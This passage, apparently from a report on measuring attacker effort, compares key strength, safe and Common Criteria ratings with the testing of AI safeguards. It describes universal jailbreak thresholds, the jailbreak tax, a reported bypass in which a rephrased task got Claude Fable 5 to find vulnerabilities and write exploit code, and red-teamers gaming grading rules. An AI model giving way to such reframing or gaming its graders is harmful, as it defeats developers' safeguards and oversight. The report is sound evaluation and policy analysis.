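An attacker who finds a mistake in the software can often avoid the hard computation. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed code that supplied most of the randomness for new keys. Until someone noticed in 2008, an affected machine could generate only 32,768 different keys of a given type and size, so keys that appeared to have 80 or 112 bits of security had only 15.

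In 2017 researchers found that chips made by Infineon, including those in Estonia's identity cards, chose their primes in a predictable pattern. They estimated that breaking a vulnerable 2,048-bit key would cost $20,000 to $40,000, and a 1,024-bit key less than $100. Neither this flaw nor Debian's weakened RSA itself, and longer keys would not have protected Debian's users.

A level in bits applies to an algorithm's design, not to the product an attacker faces, which may also contain programming errors. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that its model Claude Mythos Preview found such errors in several major cryptographic libraries before it found any flaws in the algorithms.

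### Choosing a key for a future year

Encryption has to last as long as the secret it protects. Michael Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul (2001) proposed a way to plan for this in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*. The user picks a year in which DES still offered adequate protection, by default 1982, and adds enough bits to offset attackers' gains since then.

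They assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. For a cipher that nobody can break faster than by guessing, the required strength in year *y* is

56 + (y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10) bits.

For 2026 that gives 56 + 29.3 + 4.4, or 90 bits after rounding up. For RSA they added a third trend, that better algorithms halve the computation needed for factoring every 18 months, and got a key length of 2,236 bits for 2026. By their standard, a 2,048-bit key was adequate until 2022.

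Published factoring algorithms have improved more slowly than that, so the RSA figures look cautious so far. The method's assumptions are explicit, so a user who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate. But the method assumes steady mathematical progress, which fits factoring much better than it fits SIKE.

### Attacks found with AI in 2026

HAWK, a digital signature system, is a recent example of a sudden drop in strength. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that a team including researchers at Leiden University and CWI designed it to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in another NIST competition. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had developed in about 60 hours, at a usage cost of roughly $100,000.

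Earlier research had shown that a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow an attack if it could be found efficiently, and the model found one. The expected number of operations needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. At a billion operations a second, recovery would take under five minutes instead of 585 years. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, which removes much of the reason for choosing HAWK.

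The researcher who guided the model was not a specialist in lattice cryptography and mostly advised on managing the project. So two years without a published break had been weak evidence of strength, at least against this attacker. The $100,000 covered only the discovery, and anyone who understands the attack can now use it for the price of the computation.

The same model made much less progress against AES. With a 128-bit key, the cipher scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin remains. The new attack on seven rounds is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, a loss of about eight to ten bits, but the attacker must first obtain the encryption of about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The full cipher has three more rounds than the attack covers. The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers took nearly a month to convince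 themselves that it was correct. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green also judged the two results very different in quality.

AES's reputation may also have protected it a little. Anthropic reports that the model at first treated the cipher as too well studied to attack and gave up, and that a researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new.

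In November Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. The number of operations it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had expected. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on lattices of this type, but the result has so far not reduced the strength in bits of the affected systems. At the sizes people use, CIRG estimates that the attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks do. Its advantage appears only as one dimension of the lattice grows, and both standards fix that dimension at 256. Keegan Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that the algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography. Otto reports that Anthropic is nonetheless somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long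 run, and CIRG expects improved versions of the algorithm soon.

The most serious news of the year came in a joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), published on 5 December, which gave no numbers. The companies disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics and have always been there. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

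The companies didn't name the weakened systems or publish their methods, so outsiders can only guess how much strength was lost. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai quotes, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might still serve as a stopgap, but nobody has confirmed this. NIST's table gives those curves 128 bits, which may still be accurate for the published attacks. If Valsorda is right, that figure overstates the work needed by anyone who knows the unpublished attacks.

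### What AI safeguards lack

Even after such a year, cryptographers can say far more about attacker effort than AI developers can, partly because their targets don't change. RSA Laboratories published RSA-896 in 2001, and Weis factored the same number 25 years later. Anyone could check his answer by multiplication. AI developers replace their models and retrain their classifiers every few months, so the hours testers spend on one version are an uncertain guide to the next.

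Cryptographers also have a formula for how much computation the best known attack requires, so they can use numbers they have factored to estimate the work needed for numbers too large to factor. AI developers have no such formula for jailbreaks. If testers fail for 100 hours, a developer can't calculate whether they would have succeeded after 110 hours or 10,000.

Cryptography also has a much longer record of public attempts. Researchers have been attacking RSA since 1977 and AES since the late 1990s, and a successful attack makes a researcher's career. HAWK had only two years of review, and most AI safeguards have had less. Failed attempts are informative only if people report them, which is why CIRG asked AI companies to disclose which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Long scrutiny doesn't guarantee security, though. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI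 disclosed weaknesses that researchers had missed for decades.

A cryptographer can usually make an attack much harder while adding little work for the key's owner. Doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes factoring take about a billion times as much computation, while the owner's slowest routine operation takes at most about eight times as long. An AI developer can make a classifier stricter, but it will then block more harmless requests, and nobody can calculate how many more hours an attacker will need.

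## Ratings built from time, skill, knowledge and tools

Certifiers rate most protections by having skilled people attack a sample. They record the time, skill, knowledge and tools the attack took, then convert that record into a grade. They rely on testing because most protections have nothing like a key length from which to calculate their strength.

### Minutes of work on a safe

Safes are the simplest case. The US testing company UL names its safe classes after attack times. The door of a TL-15 safe has to withstand 15 minutes of attack with common hand tools, lock-picking tools, portable electric tools, grinding points, carbide drills and devices that apply pressure, and a TL-30 door has to withstand 30. Other safe grades depend only on construction. In *Safe Burglary Ratings Explained*, a locksmith's guide, a B-class safe has a steel door less than an inch thick and a C-class safe has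 a thicker one.

KL Security's *UL 687 Burglary Safe*, a dealer's page, reproduces the full list of classes. Higher classes add cutting torches and then explosives, and the suffix "X6" extends the attack from the door to all six sides. A safe in the top class, TXTL-60X6, must withstand all of these attacks for an hour.

The minutes are net working time. Safe and Vault Store, another dealer, explains that the clock runs only while a tool touches the safe, so a real burglar who stops to change tools takes far longer. A pass is a right-censored result, meaning that the testers stopped before anyone got in, so a TL-30 safe might open in the 31st minute or last for hours.

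The European standard, EN 1143-1, gives a score that also depends on the tools. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), a national adoption of the 2012 edition, has the formula:

resistance value = (t × c) + B

Here *t* is the working time in minutes, *c* is the highest coefficient of any tool the team used, and *B* is the sum of a fixed "basic value" for each tool. The coefficients run from 5 for light hand tools to 35 for heavy equipment that testers may use only on strongrooms. According to SIST's *Secure storage units* (2019), the Slovenian edition of the updated standard, the coefficient reflects noise, smoke and anything else that might get a burglar noticed, while the basic value reflects the difficulty of obtaining, carrying and powering a tool, and the knowledge needed to use it well.

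Suppose a team gets its hands into a safe after ten minutes, using tools with a top coefficient of 10 and basic values that add up to 35. The result is 10 × 10 + 35 = 135 resistance units. Ten minutes with light hand tools and a total basic value of 5 would give only 55. These are the minimum scores for some of the grades:

| Grade | Partial access (units) | Complete access (units) |
|---|---|---|
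| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| II | 50 | 80 |
| IV | 120 | 180 |
| V | 180 | 270 |
| VIII | 550 | 825 |
| X | 900 | 1,350 |

Partial access means a hole big enough for a block 125 mm across, and complete access means a much larger hole or an open door. International banks and high-end jewellers generally need grade V, according to Standards Malaysia.

The testers have advantages over a burglar because they study the manufacturer's drawings, may practise first, and choose the tools and plan they expect to give the lowest score. The grade therefore estimates how much effort the easiest attack would take a well-informed team. It doesn't cover picking the lock, which the rules forbid because locks have their own standard.

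### Scoring an attack on a computer product

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, from smartcards to operating systems. Its evaluators use a points score called attack potential. They can't simply time an attack with a drill, because one attack may need a year of study and another a leaked design document. The scheme's evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), bases the score on five factors.

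| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, longer 19; for two, three, four, five and six months the points are 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
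| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness and mounting the attack. Restricted knowledge is what a developer shares with other companies under a confidentiality agreement, while only a few named individuals have critical knowledge. The window of opportunity measures how much access an attacker needs. "Easy" means less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples of the product, and "moderate" means less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples. If the attacker can't get enough access, the attack doesn't count.

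The evaluators list the attacks they can think of, score each one, and test those whose outcome is in doubt. They then look up the score of every attack that works. The developer chooses one of five target levels in advance, VAN.1 to VAN.5, and the product fails if even one working attack takes too little effort for that level.

| Score of a successful attack | Attacker needed | Highest level the product can still pass |
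|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | None |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.2 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | VAN.3 |
| 20 to 24 | High | VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | VAN.5 |

Suppose a network device holds a secret key. An expert (6 points) extracts the key after three weeks' work (4), using a restricted design document (3), a few days of access to the device (4) and specialised measuring equipment (4). The total is 21, so the device can pass VAN.4 but fails VAN.5.

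The manual has a simpler example, a login that accepts numeric codes of four to six digits. Its rules leave 5,026 possible four-digit codes, and a lockout limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so guessing takes about 42 hours on average. A layman with no special equipment can do that within a week, which scores a single point. (The text calls this too low to count as Basic, although the table labels everything from 0 to 9 Basic. The login fails every level on either reading.)

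Under the same table, an attack on an AI model that anyone can use online would earn points only for time and expertise, because access is close to unlimited, the attacker needs only public knowledge, and a laptop is standard equipment. A jailbreak that took an expert a month to find would score 10, and the safeguard could pass VAN.5 only if an expert needed more than six months. Account bans and identity checks could add a few points by narrowing the window of opportunity.

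### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general method gives one score for the whole attack, but smartcard evaluators give two. The identification score covers developing the attack for the first time, and the exploitation score covers repeating it on another card. For AI safeguards, these correspond to discovery cost and use cost. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, makes the same split for other hardware in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices* and relates it to what happens after someone publishes a script.

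If the script in the network-device example were published, an attacker might need only proficiency (3 points), a few days (1), public knowledge (0), an afternoon with the device (1) and the same equipment (4). The score would fall from 21 to 9, and the device would no longer pass any level.

Smartcard evaluators score the two phases separately, then add the scores. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) justifies this by noting that both phases make up the complete attack. The total covers both phases, so the thresholds are higher. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, lists 31 points as the minimum for resisting a High attacker, compared with 25 in the general method.

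Adding the identification and exploitation scores obscures how hard an attack is to repeat after its details leak. One attack might score 28 for identification and 3 for exploitation, and another 16 and 15. Both total 31, but once the details are public, the first takes little effort to repeat while the second still takes real work. Jailbreaks can spread in the same way, so a single total would be a poor summary for them. Anyone using a rating such as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale needs to know whether it reflects the effort of finding a jailbreak or of using one.

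### Levels named after the attacker

Some standards define each level by the kind of attacker a system should withstand, rather than by a score. IEC 62443, the cybersecurity series for industrial plants, describes that attacker using four characteristics.

| Security level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violation | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
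| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

The definitions of levels 3 and 4 differ by only two adjectives, neither of which has a number attached. Including motivation is also unusual. Common Criteria leaves motivation out of its points table because evaluators can rarely derive a probability of attack from it and because the value of an asset is subjective.

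A plant owner divides the site into zones and sets a target level for each. The owner can also set different levels for different kinds of requirement, such as 3 for access control and 1 for confidentiality. Suppliers state which level their equipment can reach, and the owner then judges which level the installed system achieves.

Safety integrity levels also run from 1 to 4, and the same shutdown system may have both ratings, but there is no way to convert one directly into the other. A safety integrity level is a range of failure probabilities, while a security level describes a kind of attacker. To convert between them, an engineer would have to know how often each kind of attacker will try and how often they will succeed. Two identical plants could have the same security level but very different chances of a breach if only one was in a country with a hostile neighbour.

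The levels also combine differently. Two independent safety layers that each fail one time in 20 are at safety integrity level 1, and together they fail one time in 400, which is level 2. Two barriers at security level 2 don't add up to level 3, because an attacker with the skills to pass one can probably pass the other. A high rating on one scale also doesn't imply a high rating on the other. For example, the emergency controllers that attackers took over at the Middle Eastern plant in 2017 were of a type certified for safety integrity level 3.

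In 2024 the US research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for protecting AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account bans. RAND's levels resemble those of IEC 62443 but include rough attacker budgets.

| RAND level | Attacker to withstand | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
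|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

These figures make the levels much easier to argue about than "moderate" and "extended", but they describe the attacker rather than any test result. RAND listed the measures it thought each level required and judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, which would probably need help from national security agencies. Google DeepMind adopted the scale in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, recommending higher levels for models with more dangerous capabilities. RAND's proposal came with no laboratories or certificates like those of UL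 and Common Criteria, so a developer's claim to have reached level 3 is its own estimate unless outsiders check it.

### Problems with adding points

The Common Criteria manual says its point values are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may need to adjust them for different technologies. It also says the factors are not independent, since an attacker can often substitute expertise or equipment for time.

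Adding separate scores for time and skill misrepresents how they combine. An expert who needs a month scores 10, and so does a layman who needs three months, but many attacks are ones a layman couldn't complete even in thirty years. Expertise also adds the same 6 points whether the attack takes a day or half a year, although the expert's wages would be more than a hundred times as high for the longer attack. EN 1143-1 is more sensible because it multiplies the working time by the tool coefficient before adding anything. Evaluators can reduce the error by scoring the workable combination of time, skill and equipment that gives the lowest total, but only if they think of that combination.

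Each weakness also gets its own total. Several flaws might each require an attacker rated High when scored alone, but one may make another easier to exploit. The manual allows a lower rating for the combination, but the evaluator has to notice the connection.

Small disagreements between raters can move a result into a different band. In the network-device example, the attacker used a restricted design document and the score was 21. Another evaluator might classify the document as sensitive, meaning the developer limited it to particular teams. The score would then be 25, and the device would pass VAN.5. If somebody had already posted the document online, the score would be 18, and the device would fail VAN.4 as well. The manual permits intermediate values for borderline cases, which makes the jumps between scores smaller but gives raters more to disagree about.

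Safe testing has less room for this, because testers can answer most questions with a stopwatch and a list of tools. Even so, according to SIST's text, the results and their repeatability depend on the testing team's skill.

Under any of these schemes, testers can score only the attacks that someone has found, so weak or unimaginative testers make a product look stronger than it is. The Infineon chips that generated predictable keys had passed Common Criteria evaluation at a demanding level and were used for years before researchers found the flaw.

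### Keeping a rating up to date

A rating reflects the attacks and tools available when it was made. Over time, anyone can order equipment that was once bespoke, and attackers share their programs. AI is now reducing the expertise that attacks require, too. A non-specialist guided the AI attack on HAWK, and an evaluator scoring a similar attack on a product would have to decide whether it still required an expert.

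Certifiers of safes faced this problem when they revised EN 1143-1, whose list of attack tools had not changed since the standard first appeared. CEN's *Secure storage units* (2017), a draft from the European standards committee, replaced the list with a modern one and noted that safes tested under earlier editions were usually less secure than safes tested under the new one. The same grade would then have meant different things depending on the year of the test. The final version of 2019 kept the old tools for the ordinary grades, with minor changes, and put the new ones in an optional extra test. A safe that passes it carries the mark "T2" after its grade. Old and new grades remain comparable, but a buyer who doesn't know to look for the mark may get a safe that hasn't been tested against current tools.

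Common Criteria certifiers rely more on expiry and reassessment. Under the EU's version of the scheme, a certificate normally lasts at most five years. A laboratory can also reassess an unchanged product against newer attacks, and the product may lose its level as a result. Reassessment costs money and helps only if the evaluators know what attackers have learned since the first test.

Smartcard makers, laboratories and certifiers deal with that by sharing what they know. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) draws on evaluation experience and on input from the industry and a standing group of hardware-attack specialists. The specialists also maintain a limited-circulation catalogue of attack methods, so that laboratories don't have to rediscover attacks that others have already seen. Shared examples also make ratings more consistent, because two evaluators who know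 how others scored a similar attack are less likely to differ by four points. ENISA issued a second version, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), about a year later.

The pooling works partly because smartcards are similar to one another and their makers face the same attackers. European standards bodies still build on the resulting levels. The draft standard *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026) covers chips meant to withstand attackers at VAN.4 or VAN.5.

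## What counts as defeating an AI safeguard

Testers of AI safeguards have no shared standard like the fixed-size block that testers of physical safes can use to check whether a hole counts as a break-in. Each group decides for itself what an attacker must get out of a model before a safeguard counts as broken, and this choice can greatly change the measured effort. Suppose a tester works through 100 harmful requests about one kind of weapon. She gets her first useful answer after two hours, finds a method that works on half the requests after 20 hours, and finds one that works on 90% of them after 200 hours. A developer could truthfully report any of the three figures as the time it took to break the safeguard.

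Testers also have to decide how good an answer must be to count as defeating the safeguard. A model might give a vague outline, most of the steps, or everything it would have given without safeguards. The attacker's knowledge matters too, because a specialist can fill gaps that would leave a novice stuck.

The easiest definition to test is that a safeguard is defeated when an attacker gets a single harmful answer. It is also the least informative, because the AI Security Institute had found some way past every system it tested. Most measurements of effort therefore count a safeguard as defeated when an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, one method that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

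### Universal jailbreaks

Breadth matters because many serious harms take a long series of steps. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of Anthropic's filters, uses a simple model in which the steps are independent and equally difficult. If a project needs 20 answers and a jailbreak has a 75% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all 20 is 0.3%. At 95% per answer, it is 36%. The model exaggerates the protection, because an attacker can fill a gap from a textbook or with a second jailbreak. But it explains why testers treat a method that works on one request differently from one that works on nearly all of them.

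They set different thresholds. In an early test of those filters, Anthropic required a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard for the answers. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. The paper, co-written by several AI Security Institute staff, defines a universal jailbreak as a procedure that turns any question into a prompt that gets the same response as unrestricted access would. The procedure must also be automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, so a method that takes a skilled prompter's effort on every question doesn't qualify.

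The assumed attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. In the proposed test, graders score each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the model gives without safeguards. The developer then plots the number of requests each tester has fulfilled against the hours spent. Readers can use the curve to look up the effort needed to reach any number of fulfilled requests, so nobody has to choose a single pass mark in advance.

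Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, use a threshold that is easier to apply to thousands of prompts. They work with FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests leading models, and they count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each domain has 72 requests, so a jailbreak has to work on at least 55. (They also use these tests to estimate what a universal jailbreak costs in dollars.)

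An answer counts as a success only if it passes three automated graders. The first checks that the model complied, the second that the answer is relevant, and the third that it contains at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. To test the graders, team members labelled 600 attempts by hand. The graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures but missed 23.6% of the real successes.

Because the graders miss some successes, the threshold is stricter than it looks. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76% on average and barely qualify, while one that worked on 90% would score 69% and fail. In biology, where the graders missed a third of the successes, even a perfect jailbreak would usually fail. The misses are probably mostly borderline answers, so a strong jailbreak's score may drop less than this. Even so, the test probably undercounts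 universal jailbreaks and therefore overstates the effort needed to find one.

Loose grading has the opposite effect. In the red-teaming exercise that *Constitutional Classifiers* describes, successful attackers mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rules rather than the safeguards. They got credit for answers without openly asking for anything harmful.

### The jailbreak tax

Even a careful grader may not notice that a complete and relevant answer is wrong. FAR.AI's labellers were not specialists in the five domains and judged only whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess.

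In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy without having to judge weapon designs. They made models refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. In one version, they reworded school maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking so that a model's existing safeguards would block them. As a control, they reworded the same problems to be about harmless subjects such as unicorns, which no safeguard would block.

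The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses under a jailbreak:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answers. If a model normally gets 90% right and 60% under a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax, or the fraction of its normal accuracy that it loses, is one third.

Some of the eight attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tested barely reduced the model's accuracy, while the worst reduced it by 92%. The size of the drop had no clear relationship with the attack success rate. Some attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the reworded maths problems, but its accuracy fell by as much as 26%. In one case, a jailbroken model gave a detailed solution to a problem about smuggled cargo but arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20. A novice might not spot a similar error in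 a laboratory procedure, so an attack success rate can exaggerate how badly a safeguard has failed.

Nikolić and colleagues also compared three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 model and found that jailbreaks reduced the largest model's accuracy about as much as the others'. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that among newer models, the stronger ones lost much less. The researchers, all at Anthropic, tried 28 jailbreaks on five of the company's models, using five sets of biology questions. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. Much of the difference arose because the weaker models often couldn't understand prompts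 that the stronger ones could.

The most effective attack, an automated one, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. It got past Anthropic's filters on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts.

Jailbreaking can still make a model less accurate. Across the 28 jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 lost almost no accuracy on some sets of questions but up to about a quarter on others, with generally larger losses on questions that needed more reasoning. The average loss was 40% in a preliminary test on a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, and attackers increasingly use models for such tasks. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against current filters, and harmless biology questions are only a stand-in for harmful ones.

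An attacker cares more about the quality of the answer than about the percentage of performance lost to the jailbreak. Under the average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 did better on every set of questions than the slightly older Sonnet 4.5 did without one. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on this loss, the "jailbreak tax", when they argue that a model is safe. That advice is clearly right for question-answering.

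### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement over what counts as breaking a safeguard kept one of the most capable AI models offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It also gave a small group of trusted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, named Claude Mythos 5, for defensive security work.

Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read their paper, described the experiment in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but cooperated when they phrased the task differently. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several vulnerabilities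 and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy was among the technology leaders who raised concerns about Anthropic's models that week, according to a Reuters source in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

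The government cited national security. Officials feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. According to CyberScoop, they reasoned from Amazon's success that if researchers in the United States could do it, foreign adversaries could too. This is a reasonable inference about effort, since the Amazon team had needed three days at most and a foreign intelligence agency could spend far longer, but it doesn't establish what the adversaries would gain.

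Anthropic based its objection on that gap. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It argued that recalling models on those grounds would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

Anthropic later explained how it distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and Fable 5's margin was wider than any earlier model's. A minor jailbreak only gets through requests in that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as minor because much weaker models could do the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and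 the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, down to Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit.

The effort needed to break Fable 5's safeguards therefore depends on what counts as a break. They lasted at most three days if any bypass counts, but they were still unbroken on 30 June if only a universal jailbreak counts, which makes that result right-censored.

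Many outside security experts agreed with Anthropic. In a piece published by Luta Security, Moussouris called the order "misguided" and said that fixing the behaviour would only make the model worse for defenders. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that the behaviour was "not a guardrail bypass" at all. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, which Anthropic had sent her to ask for her opinion. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter arguing that other leading models had the same issue. It had more than 40 signatories within two days, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and later about 100. But the commentator mtslive, in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, thought the government deserved some benefit of the doubt because it had acted on urgent information from a trusted company that had, if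 anything, reason to favour Anthropic.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, although the company ran the tests itself. It is weaker evidence about what the same method might have produced on harder targets, and officials had even less evidence when they issued the order.

The dispute ended with a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts more ordinary coding work, as Moussouris had partly predicted. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

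### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

During the dispute, nobody had an agreed way to rate how serious the finding was. Software companies can use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for flaws in programs, but AI developers had no equivalent for jailbreaks. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

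| Axis | Question | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Harm |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | Harm |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work and prompting skill does someone who knows the technique need to mount an attack? | Effort (use cost) |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Effort (discovery cost) |

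The sum of the four scores gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

Less effort means a higher score on the two effort axes. These axes also measure skill at prompting, while capability gain depends on skill at hacking, so a jailbreak might be simple to carry out but produce output that only a security expert could use. If many of the results are wrong and the attacker has to pick out the good ones, capability gain falls, so the scale partly accounts for the jailbreak tax.

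Neither pair of axes measures only one thing. Breadth also affects effort, because an attacker who can reuse one technique on many targets spends less effort on each. Discoverability partly reflects publicity. A technique that took months of specialist work scores zero while it remains confidential, but it gets the maximum score once somebody posts it online, even though the model and its safeguards haven't changed.

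Adding the axes together hides some of this information, as it does in Common Criteria scoring. A jailbreak that greatly helps experts but is very hard to find could end up at the same level as a public one that helps only a little, even though the first might call for monitoring a few capable groups and the second for a quick fix. Addition would make sense if each point stood for a fixed multiple of risk, because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. But Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic only "in spirit", so the separate scores are better for estimating effort.

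If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Otherwise, the sum of the axis scores sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair was likely soon, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous in combination with another. The minimum prevents a developer from arguing the level down after the axes have been scored, but not from scoring the axes too leniently.

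Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have had a high capability gain and a serious rating. If someone gets the same output from a model today, even with the same effort, the gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

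By the same rule, the Amazon finding would probably rate CJS-0, given Anthropic's tests on weaker models. Its ease of weaponization might also have been low, since Moussouris reported that the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the output into test scripts. The company at the centre of the dispute wrote the rule afterwards, but the principle is sound because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little extra harm.

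Under this rule, however, the tools that set the baseline include other companies' AI models. If several developers release equally capable models with weak safeguards, each can point to the others and give a jailbreak of its own model a low score, even though together they have made attacks much easier. A CJS rating can therefore fall because other available tools have become more dangerous.

Outsiders currently have little say in the ratings. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a shared rating system covering capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

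Some ratings leave out effort. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, describes its scoring in *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The score gives 40% of the weight to the range of companies and models affected, 30% to flexibility across subjects and 30% to how dangerous the output is, so a jailbreak found in ten minutes can score the same as one that took ten weeks.

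## Timed attacks by experts

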